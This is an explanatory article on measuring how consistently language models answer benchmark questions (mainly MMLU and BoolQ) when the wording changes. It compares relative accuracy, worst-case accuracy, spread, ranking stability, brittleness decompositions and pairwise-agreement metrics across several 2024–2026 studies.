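# Consistency of language model answers under small prompt rewordings as a robustness measure

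## The benchmarks, the prompts and the three things being tested

A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is after a given text, and it answers questions by continuing that text. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A benchmark normally words each question only one way, but users phrase the same question in many ways. Some researchers therefore reword benchmark questions without changing their meaning and check whether the model's answers stay the same. They usually call this testing robustness.

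*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) includes an example item (a benchmark question with its reference answer) about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The first version describes his view that some motives are "more imperative to survival than others" and asks which of four approaches expresses it. The second version replaces "motives" with "motivations" and the quoted phrase with "more crucial to existence than others", and it also changes the answer options.

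| Option | Original wording | Wording with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| A | Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| B | Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| C | Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| D | Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities |

D is the correct answer to both versions. Suppose a model picks D for the original version and A for the reworded one. (This example is hypothetical because Kostić and colleagues give each model's totals, not its answer to this item.) Someone who grades only the original version would count a success and couldn't tell from the accuracy that it depended on the phrase "hierarchy of needs".

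Computing a second accuracy on the reworded items doesn't show how many items switch between right and wrong. A model that scores 80% on 100 items in both wordings may get the same 80 right each time. It may also get 60 right in both wordings, 20 only in the first and another 20 only in the second, so that 40 items switch.

The Maslow item also shows how hard it is to keep meaning fixed. "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and a student who knew it by that name might well hesitate over a "ladder of necessities". Kostić and colleagues had a language model choose the synonyms and told it to leave technical terms alone, but it replaced this one anyway. A rewording is therefore a change that is *meant* to preserve the meaning, and so the correct answer.

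### MMLU and BoolQ

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject, and five more per subject serve as worked examples.

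Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and untrained people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam results where these exist and an educated guess where they do not. In 2020, the largest and strongest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%.

BoolQ tests reading more than stored knowledge. Each item has a short Wikipedia passage and a yes/no question. For example, the answer to "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" is no, because according to the passage, this ice hockey team reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost.

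Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *BoolQ* from anonymised Google search queries that begin with a word such as "did", "is" or "can". They kept a query only if a Wikipedia page appeared among the first five results. Annotators then decided whether the question was clear, looked for a passage that answered it, and marked yes or no. This process produced about 13,000 questions, and another 3,000 came from an older dataset, Natural Questions. Roughly 9,400 are for training, 3,200 for development and 3,200 for testing. Because the people who typed the queries wanted to know something, few of the questions simply repeat a sentence of the passage. Clark and colleagues found that 38.7% require only recognising a paraphrase.

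On BoolQ, 62% is a better baseline than the 50% expected from coin tosses, because about 62% of the reference answers are "yes" and a program that always prints "yes" would score that much. The human figure of 90% is a check on the answer key. Three of the researchers relabelled 110 examples, agreeing on an answer for each, and the original annotations matched theirs 90% of the time. Of the eleven mismatches, six were debatable and five were mistakes by the annotator. When a model scores above 90%, a fair share of its remaining "errors" may well be faults in the key.

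Both benchmarks have largely stopped distinguishing between strong models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places frontier systems at or above the human level on MMLU and on SuperGLUE, the collection of language tasks that includes BoolQ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) calls MMLU scores above 90% routine for frontier models. Frontier developers have stopped publishing these scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no plain MMLU score for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. They did find a score of 91.6% for Claude Opus 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with over 12,000 questions and ten options, and 90.6% on the original MMLU for an Indian model, Sarvam-105B.

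BoolQ scores from 2026 vary widely. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 91.3% on 3,270 BoolQ items for a model that scores 81.4% on MMLU. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports 49.8% for a model of about a billion parameters, which is about chance and well below the score from always answering yes.

A benchmark too saturated to rank the best models can still test rewordings, because the informative items are those a model already answers correctly in their original wording. Contamination is a more serious problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classes 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated under a conservative detection rule, and 66.7% in the worst-affected subject, so models may have seen these questions during training. A model that has memorised a question in its published wording can fail when the wording changes. That failure would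 result from memorisation and might not recur on a question the model hasn't seen.

### What goes into a prompt

The prompt is all the text a model receives, including the item. Hendrycks and colleagues' MMLU prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about a named subject. Up to five worked examples follow, each with its correct letter. The item and its lettered options come next, and the prompt ends with "Answer:", so that the natural continuation is a letter. Researchers call a prompt with worked examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. The layout has lasted, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes the same lettered options and closing "Answer:" for tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

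Parts of the prompt that carry no information about the question still change the score. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% on MMLU without worked examples and 43.9% with them. Adding examples can also change which of two models scores higher. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model family, reports base-model results in which one model beats another by 77.35 to 74.59 on the plain MMLU prompt but loses by 71.91 to 76.70 when the prompt includes five examples.

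### Reading off the answer

There are two common ways to turn a model's output into a choice among options. The first, log-likelihood scoring, does not let the model write at all. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which it processes text). The evaluator feeds in the prompt up to "Answer:", looks up the probabilities of the four letters and takes the largest:

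$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(k \mid \text{prompt})$$

A variant scores the text of each option instead of its letter. As *Byte Language Models* (2026) sets out, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that make up the option, each conditional on what precedes it, and ranks the options by the total:

$$S(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

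Every term in this sum is negative or zero, so longer options tend to get lower scores, and some evaluators correct for length. Rewording an option can lower its score just because a synonym splits into more tokens than the word it replaces.

Scoring a model on the answer's letter or on its text can give very different results. In *Think Twice*, a model that scores 74.59 on standard MMLU scores 47.99 in the cloze format, where the evaluator typically leaves out the list of options and scores each answer's text as a continuation. A weaker model in the same comparison scores almost the same in both formats, 39.62 and 38.80. One plausible reason is that matching an answer to a letter is a separate skill, which weaker models lack. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined that skill in the Chinchilla models with a synthetic test that required no factual knowledge, only picking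 the option that showed a given token.

The second way to get a model's answer is to let it write freely and have a script parse the text. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for UnifiedQA, choosing the option that shared the most tokens with the model's output. For arithmetic problems, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* describes a script that takes the number after a fixed marker and strips commas, currency symbols and trailing zeros. Parsing works when a provider does not disclose probabilities, and it lets the model reason before answering. But if a rewording leads the model to put its answer somewhere the script does not check, the evaluator records a changed or missing answer even though the model made the same choice.

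Written answers also involve chance, which evaluators control through a setting called temperature. If the model assigns a raw score $z_i$ to token $i$, the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the model samples each token from its own probabilities, and as $T$ approaches 0 it increasingly favors the most probable token. If a model puts 55% on "yes" and 45% on "no", two runs of the *identical* prompt at $T = 1$ give different answers with probability $2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45$, or just under a half. An evaluator who compares one run per wording can easily mistake this sampling noise for an effect of the wording, so Kostić and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed.

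### Kinds of rewording

The Sharks question can illustrate the kinds of rewording that researchers use. The examples are constructed.

| Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup? | Have the San Jsoe Sharks won a Stanely Cup? |
| Casing and spacing | same question | have the san jose sharks  won a stanley cup ? |
| Synonyms | same question | Have the San Jose Sharks captured a Stanley Cup? |
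| Changed syntax | same question | Has a Stanley Cup been won by the San Jose Sharks? |
| Dialect (here Singapore English) | same question | San Jose Sharks got win Stanley Cup before or not? |
| Instruction paraphrase | Use the passage to answer yes or no. | Read the passage, then reply with yes or no. |
| Answer-format template | Answer: | The correct option, (A) yes or (B) no, is |

Paraphrasing the instructions or changing the answer template doesn't alter the item itself, so it is easy to be confident that the correct answer stays the same. Changes to casing and spacing are nearly as safe. Synonyms are riskier, as Maslow's ladder shows, and a typo can turn one word into another.

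To limit the risk when changing syntax, Kostić and colleagues first ran a parser, a program that identifies a sentence's subject, verb and objects. They then applied one of eight set transformations, such as active to passive, only if the sentence had the parts that the transformation requires. A language model made the change in the main clause and left embedded clauses as they were.

### Three properties of one item

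The model's answer to an item $x$ is $f(x)$, and the correct answer is $y(x)$. A rewording $r$ keeps the correct answer the same, $y(r(x)) = y(x)$, and the test is whether the model's answer also stays the same, $f(r(x)) = f(x)$. For example, a model that answers "no" when asked whether the Sharks have won a Stanley Cup should also answer "no" when asked whether they ever took the trophy. Agreement is the share of cases in which the model's two answers match. The answers don't have to be correct, so a model that wrongly says "yes" to both versions still counts as agreeing.

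If the question is instead "Have the San Jose Sharks reached a Stanley Cup final?", the passage and most of the words stay the same, but the correct answer becomes yes. This is a contrast edit $c$, a small change that alters the correct answer, so $y(c(x)) \neq y(x)$. A model passes if it gives the new correct answer, $f(c(x)) = y(c(x))$, and here it fails if it still answers "no". Researchers collect such items into contrast sets, and one exists for BoolQ.

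Logic also ties together the answers to separate questions. Ask whether the Sharks have reached at least one final, at least two, and at least three. The passage supports yes, no, no. Even without the passage some patterns are impossible, since a team with two finals has at least one, and so a "yes" can never come after a "no" in this series. If the model gives probabilities, they must fall or stay level:

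$$P(\text{at least 1}) \geq P(\text{at least 2}) \geq P(\text{at least 3})$$

A monotonicity check tests for this order. It needs no answer key, so a model that answers yes to all three questions passes even though two of its answers are wrong.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that always prints "no" agrees perfectly across rewordings and never breaks the order in the series about finals, but it fails every contrast edit that turns a "no" into a "yes". A program that switched its answer whenever the text changed would pass those contrast edits and fail the rewordings. A model could also answer, in every wording tried, that the Sharks have won a Stanley Cup and that they have never reached a final. It would then agree perfectly across rewordings while contradicting itself.

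Only the first property is about rewording, but researchers use "robustness" for all three. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" when its input changes. If the model answered the original question correctly, a stable answer to a rewording is also correct, but a stable answer to a contrast edit is wrong, because the edit changes the correct answer. The survey's dimensions of robustness include paraphrases, typos, self-contradiction and breaches of logical consistency. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, cites BoolQ and contrast sets as robustness benchmarks. Clark and colleagues published BoolQ with one wording per question and no contrast edits, so accuracy on BoolQ alone measures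 none of the three properties.

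## How much accuracy survives a rewording

The easiest way to test a model on reworded questions is to compute its accuracy a second time and compare. Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ items under the original wording, numbered 0, and under several rewordings, numbered from 1 upwards. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy under wording $j$ is then

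$$A_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{ij}$$

Evaluators summarise these accuracies in several ways. The table shows each summary for a made-up model that scores 80% with the original wording and 82%, 80%, 78% and 70% with four rewordings.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | $A_j / A_0$ | What share of the original accuracy is left after this rewording? | 1.025, 1.00, 0.975, 0.875 |
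| Worst-case accuracy | $\min_j A_j$ | How low can the score fall under an unlucky wording? | 70% |
| Spread | $\max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$ | How far could someone move the score by choosing the wording? | 12 points |
| Mean | average of all $A_j$ | What accuracy should a user expect who picks one of these wordings at random? | 78% |
| Quantile | the accuracy that a chosen share of wordings stays at or below | What does a typical wording, or a fairly bad one, give? | median 80% |
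| Rank change | order of several models under each wording | Would another wording have put a different model first? | needs a second model |

Spread is the most relevant measure when a developer may have tried several prompts and published the best result. FormatSpread, a method from Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024), measures the spread caused by formatting alone. According to Kostić and colleagues' summary of that work, changes in casing, spacing and option numbering produced a significant spread on multiple-choice and classification tasks, regardless of model size.

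Spread grows with the number of wordings tried, even when the wordings make no real difference. If accuracies vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the expected spread is about 2.3 points for five wordings, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Spreads from studies that used different numbers of wordings therefore can't be compared directly. Quantiles such as the median or tenth percentile don't have this problem, because trying more wordings makes their estimates more precise without systematically raising or lowering them.

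Worst-case accuracy has a stricter version, which counts an item only if the model answers it correctly in every wording:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j Y_{ij}$$

$W$ cannot exceed the accuracy under the worst single wording, and it is usually lower because the model fails on different items under different wordings. Bowen Cao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of equivalent queries paraphrased by a language model. According to Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in *Brittlebench*, Cao's group argues that the worst case is a lower bound on what a model can do and is more informative than the average. That holds only if every paraphrase is sound. If each of ten paraphrases independently has a 2% chance of spoiling an item, about 18% of items will have at least one faulty version, and $W$ could count all of them as wrong even for a perfect model.

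A mean or a quantile is less sensitive to one bad paraphrase, but it depends heavily on which wordings are in the set. Adding a dozen harmless spacing changes will raise the mean without making the model more reliable.

### COMPL-AI's MMLU test

Guldimann and colleagues use relative accuracy in their COMPL-AI suite. They draw 500 MMLU items at random and apply ten changes to them, one at a time: dialect, typos, misspellings, filler words, contractions ("do not" to "don't"), expansions (the reverse), added spaces, gender changes, synonyms and lowercasing. Each prompt includes five worked examples. For the score, they divide the accuracy on the changed items by the accuracy on the unchanged ones and cap the result at 1:

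$$\min\left\{1, \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{unperturbed}}}\right\}$$

If a model gets 80% of the original items right and 76% of the changed ones, its score is 76/80, or 0.95. Guldimann and colleagues published scores for eleven models in 2024, but not for a twelfth, Claude 3 Opus. Plain MMLU accuracy is shown here beside the scores for comparison.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Relative accuracy, capped |
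|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.54 | 0.94 |

These models are old by now, and the project's code repository, *COMPL-AI* from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a public leaderboard with later results. But the 2024 scores still show the problem with the measure. Plain accuracy ranges from 0.47 to 0.81, while the robustness scores are all within 0.06 of each other and two are at the maximum.

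Part of this ceiling probably comes from items that a change doesn't alter. An item without a phrase such as "do not" or "is not" has nothing to contract, and an item that mentions no people has no gender to swap. The average counts these items as if they had survived the change. If contractions affect 10% of the items and a model loses a fifth of its correct answers among those, its relative accuracy is still about 0.98.

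Guessing also inflates relative accuracy. A model that picks among four options at random scores 25% in any wording, so its relative accuracy is about 1.00 even though it understands nothing. To correct for this, one could subtract 25 points from both accuracies before dividing. With the figures in the table, Llama 2-13B falls from 0.94 to about 0.89, while Llama 3-70B stays at roughly 0.99.

Guldimann and colleagues describe the score as clipped and averaged across all perturbations and questions, which could mean averaging before capping or capping before averaging. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on the original items, 76% under five of the changes and 84% under the other five. If the evaluator averages first, the mean accuracy is 80% and the score is 1.00. If the evaluator caps each ratio first, the five improvements count as 1.00 and the five losses as 0.95, so the score is 0.975. The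 difference of 0.025 is nearly half the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

Capping each ratio also has a bias. Suppose that a change has no real effect, so that the true ratio is 1, and that the measured ratio varies around it with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The cap removes the upward errors and keeps the downward ones, so the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1 - 0.4\sigma$$

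With $\sigma = 0.02$ this comes to 0.992, and a perfectly stable model would look very slightly unstable.

How large is the sampling error with 500 items? It depends on how many answers switch. If $b$ items go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the ratio is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n A_0}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Llama 2-13B answers about 270 of 500 items correctly, so a score of 0.94 corresponds to a net loss of about 16 correct answers. The standard error of that score is about 0.015 if 16 items went wrong and none went right, and about 0.026 if 33 went wrong and 17 went right. The 95% margin for a single rewording is therefore roughly 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction. Averaging over ten rewordings shrinks the margin, but by less than ten independent samples would, because every rewording uses the same 500 items.

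This assumes that both accuracies come from the same 500 items. Guldimann and colleagues compare with "the unperturbed MMLU benchmark score", which could also mean the accuracy on the whole benchmark. In that case, the ratio would directly depend on how hard the 500 sampled items happened to be. The margin of error for Llama 2-13B would be about 0.08, wider than the whole range of published scores, and averaging over ten changes wouldn't reduce it because all ten use the same items. Either way, I wouldn't treat a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between models as meaningful.

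### Do the ten changes keep the meaning?

Guldimann and colleagues call all ten changes semantically preserving. Contractions, filler words and added spaces generally do preserve a question's meaning. Lowercasing usually does too, but it erases the difference between the genotypes "Aa" and "aa" in a genetics question, or between Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide) in a chemistry question that mentions both. Replacing words in a technical term with synonyms can destroy its meaning, as happened to "Maslow's hierarchy of needs".

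Rewordings that change a person's gender are hard to score because gender sometimes affects the correct answer. The buyer's gender is irrelevant to a question about contract law, so a model that changes its answer when the gender changes is making a rather worrying mistake. In a medical question, however, gender can determine the answer. A son who inherits a recessive mutation on the X chromosome from his carrier mother will have the disease, while a daughter who inherits the same mutation will usually be a carrier. Changing the child's gender therefore changes the correct answer, which makes the rewording a contrast edit, and a model that correctly changes its answer loses a point for consistency.

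The list resembles one from HELM, a broad evaluation suite that also alters its test questions with typos, dialect and gender changes. Guldimann and colleagues don't credit HELM in their description of the test, so the overlap only suggests a connection. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper on HELM, lists robustness perturbations and fairness perturbations separately in its table of contents. This division is sensible because typos test whether a model copes with noise, while gender and dialect changes test whether it treats groups of people alike, and a developer would fix the two problems differently. COMPL-AI's test combines both in one robustness average.

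The gender changes probably lower the scores only slightly. Even if the swap altered the correct answer to 2% of the items, a perfect model would score 0.98 on that change and average 0.998 across all ten changes.

### Synonyms, typos and blank lines

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on more items. In one, Kostić and colleagues ran 23 models, from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on 15,858 MMLU questions without worked examples. They compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on two reworded versions, one using synonyms and one using different syntax. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 points with changed syntax. The loss from synonyms was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models on McNemar's test, which uses only the items that switched between right and wrong.

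Kostić and colleagues repeated the comparison on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, and on AMEGA, where it writes free answers to clinical questions. Synonyms again did more harm than syntax changes, but the gap was small. On SQuAD, the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with syntax changes. They conclude that language models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar. That conclusion is stronger than the accuracies support, because the synonym changes were bigger. They could replace most content words, including those in the answer options, while the syntax changes reached only some main clauses.

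They also found that larger models lost more points to synonyms on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less. A good part of the MMLU result arises because the smallest models score so close to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, that they have almost nothing to lose. Gemma-3-270M, at 13.3%, even improved by 0.3 points. The next table is calculated from the published figures for three model families, leaving out the two models at or below chance level. The last column gives the share of the accuracy above 25% that survived the synonyms.

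| Model | Original | With synonyms | Relative accuracy | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8 | 36.1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 51.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | 62.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5 | 67.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 51.0 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 54.7 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 71.1 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
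| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 56.3 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2 | 68.8 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 76.1 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

In the last column, the Gemma models are nearly equal, and the largest Llama and Qwen models do somewhat better than the smallest. So a study can report that larger models are less, equally or more robust on the same data, depending on whether it measures lost points, relative accuracy or accuracy above chance. Accuracy above chance seems the fairest measure for a four-option test, though it assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to guess any option.

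Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of prompt change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and tested six open-weight models along with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The changes included typos, deleted stop words (short function words such as "the"), added personas, paraphrases, and extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. They scored the open models by log-likelihood and asked the two commercial models to answer with only a letter.

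The best-known figure from this study is an accuracy loss of up to about 12%. The largest average loss in its tables is 12.83 points, for Qwen3-4B with worked examples. Padding with line breaks lowered its accuracy from 55.96% to 43.13% without changing a word of any question. Claude 4.5 Opus was barely affected by padding but lost about 2% on MMLU when the questions contained typos. Over all six benchmarks, it lost 4.28 points with typos and 6.49 with runs of extra spaces between words.

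The published averages are enough to calculate the other measures. In the table below, the two commercial models answered without worked examples, and the other models answered with them.

| Model | Original | Mean over changes | Worst change | Best result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 78.64 | 77.16 | 72.15 (extra spaces) | 80.10 | 7.95 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 69.95 | 64.65 (typos) | 74.80 | 10.15 |
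| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.84 | 60.65 | 55.46 (stop words deleted) | 63.29 | 7.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.20 | 60.08 | 51.58 (line breaks) | 63.71 | 12.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.96 | 53.43 | 43.13 (line breaks) | 57.12 | 13.99 |

Dividing the mean by the original accuracy gives relative accuracies between 0.95 and 0.98, similar to COMPL-AI's. Using the worst change instead of the mean gives 0.92 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.77 for Qwen3-4B. An average over many mild changes can therefore hide a large loss, such as Qwen3-4B losing almost a quarter of its accuracy because of a few line breaks.

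These results may understate GPT-5's performance, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and treat the result as a lower bound. Deleting stop words is also doubtful as a rewording, because some stop-word lists include "not", and removing it would reverse a question's meaning.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on paraphrases. Kostić and colleagues found a large loss from synonyms, but Romanou and colleagues found that replacing words raised the accuracy of every open model by 0.1 to 2.0 points and left Claude 4.5 Opus unchanged. Only GPT-5 lost much, at 4.83 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote their paraphrases, may have put the questions into more standard language that is easier for other models. Another likely reason is that Kostić and colleagues also put synonyms into the answer options, where technical names tend to be. GPT-4o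 paraphrased the questions, and three annotators gave about 98% of their quality ratings as 4 or 5 out of 5. If the answer options explain the difference, some of the 7.72-point loss comes from lost meaning, and rewording only the questions would show how much.

For the other changes, Romanou and colleagues checked whether the meaning stayed the same by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, before and after the change. The average similarity was 0.962, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. This is a weak check, since a sentence and its negation can also have similar embeddings.

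The effects of multiple changes also add up, but not in a simple way. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in sequence to MMLU for Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered accuracy by as much as 45%, and the order of the changes mattered. Users make several mistakes in one message, so tests of single changes probably underestimate the loss of accuracy on messy input.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers helped only a little. For Claude 4.5 Opus, it reduced the average loss due to typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Romanou and colleagues conclude that worked examples raise accuracy but make it more brittle, but their averages only partly support this. The loss with worked examples was larger for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, about the same for Qwen3-32B, and smaller for all three Llama models.

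### Changes in ranking

Many people use benchmarks only to decide which of several models is best. An eight-point drop doesn't affect that decision if every model drops by eight. But Moran Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) ran large evaluations with many prompts and found, according to Kostić and colleagues, that paraphrasing the task instructions alone can reverse the order of two models.

The 2026 results look inconsistent at first. Kostić and colleagues found MMLU rankings nearly unchanged, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for syntax. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Kendall's $\tau$ compares every pair of models and subtracts the share of pairs whose order flipped from the share whose order held:

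$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Among 23 models there are 253 pairs, so $\tau = 0.98$ means that two or three pairs swapped order. Romanou and colleagues would count that as a changed ranking. Their 63% includes every case in which the order of their six open models differs, even if only one pair of neighbours swaps.

Whether rewording changes a ranking also depends on how close the models' scores are. The 23 models range from 13% to 86% on MMLU, so swapping synonyms will not bring the lowest near the highest. Without worked examples, three of the six open models tested by Romanou and colleagues average between 54% and 59% and the other three between 46% and 49%, so a two-point shift is enough to change their order. Padding with line breaks had a larger effect, lowering the rank correlation (Spearman's, where 1 means an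 identical order) to 0.63 without worked examples, while extra spaces around punctuation left it at 0.91.

Rankings were less stable on the other two benchmarks of Kostić and colleagues. On SQuAD, $\tau$ was 0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for syntax, or roughly nine and sixteen reversed pairs of models. GPT-OSS-120B rose from fourteenth place to ninth after the change in syntax. The wording therefore matters when choosing between neighbours on a leaderboard, though it can safely be ignored when choosing between a strong and a weak model.

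### Hard items and unstable items

All the measures so far except $W$ are computed from total scores, so items that switch in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right, and after a rewording it gets ten of those wrong and ten of the other 20 right. Relative accuracy is 1.00, the spread is zero, the worst case is 80% and the ranking stays the same. Only $W$ reflects the change, because the model gets just 70 items right under both wordings.

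Romanou and colleagues have a more refined way to find such switches. They take the whole grid of right and wrong answers $Y_{ij}$ and split its variance in two:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\big(\bar{Y}_i\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of wordings in which the model gets item $i$ right. The first part is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when the model gets the same item right in one wording and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

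In the 100-item example, overall accuracy is 0.8, so the total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Eighty items never switch, so their variance across wordings is zero. The other twenty are right half the time, so each has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The average variance over all 100 items is 0.05. The brittleness score is therefore $0.05 / 0.16$, or about 31%, even though the model's relative accuracy is perfect.

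Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance to prompt changes for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from prompt changes, while on the other four benchmarks most of it came from the items. They interpret this as saturation, meaning that the models have reached a similar level of knowledge on MMLU and GPQA, so the remaining differences reflect how each model handles the wording.

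That may be right for MMLU, but I doubt it for GPQA, because guessing would produce the same pattern. If a model can only guess, and its pick among the four options depends on accidents of the wording, it will answer every item correctly in about a quarter of the wordings. No item will be consistently easier than another, so with enough wordings nearly all of the variance will count as brittleness. GPQA's questions are hard enough that a model with eight billion parameters must be guessing at many of them.

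The method also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to an identical prompt. This is true of log-likelihood scoring but less certain for GPT-5, which wrote its answers through a commercial interface. Any sampling noise in those answers would count as brittleness. The score is a share of the variance, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model lost. A model could have a high brittleness score and the same accuracy with every wording.

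This decomposition still records only whether each answer was right or wrong. If the correct answer is D and a model picks B in one wording and C in another, it is wrong both times and the grid shows no change. To detect the change, the evaluator has to compare the answers themselves. LatticeFlow AI, one of the organisations behind COMPL-AI, does this in a separate robustness test, in which a second model judges whether the replies to the original and altered prompts are equivalent.

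## Whether the same item gets the same answer

Suppose a model is given a four-option item worded five ways and picks B, B, B, C and B. Researchers measure the agreement between such answers in several ways, and these five can score from 0.36 to 0.8 depending on the measure.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest measure is the majority share, the share of wordings that give the most common answer. Here it is 4/5, or 0.8. Another is pairwise agreement. Five answers form ten pairs, and the four Bs account for six matching ones, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. If $n_c$ of the $m$ wordings give answer $c$, the two measures are

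$$\text{majority share} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) points out that pairwise agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of an item get the same answer.

A third option is entropy, which measures how widely the answers scatter. With $p_c = n_c/m$,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

For the example, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all five answers matched and 2 bits if a model spread its answers evenly over the four options. Majority share counts only the most common answer, so B, B, B, C, C and B, B, B, C, D both score 0.6. The two sets differ in pairwise agreement (0.4 against 0.3) and entropy (0.97 against 1.37 bits).

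Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, a robustness test suite from NVIDIA, use the pairwise version. Their consistency rate averages it over all items $Q_k$ in a dataset $Q$, where $Y_k$ is the set of answers to item $k$:

$$CR = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{Q_k \in Q} \; \sum_{i<j} \frac{\text{sim}(y_i, y_j)}{\binom{|Y_k|}{2}}$$

On multiple-choice items, $\text{sim}$ is 1 if the two answer letters are the same and 0 otherwise. On mathematics problems, an algebra program checks whether the two answers are equivalent, so 0.5 matches ½.

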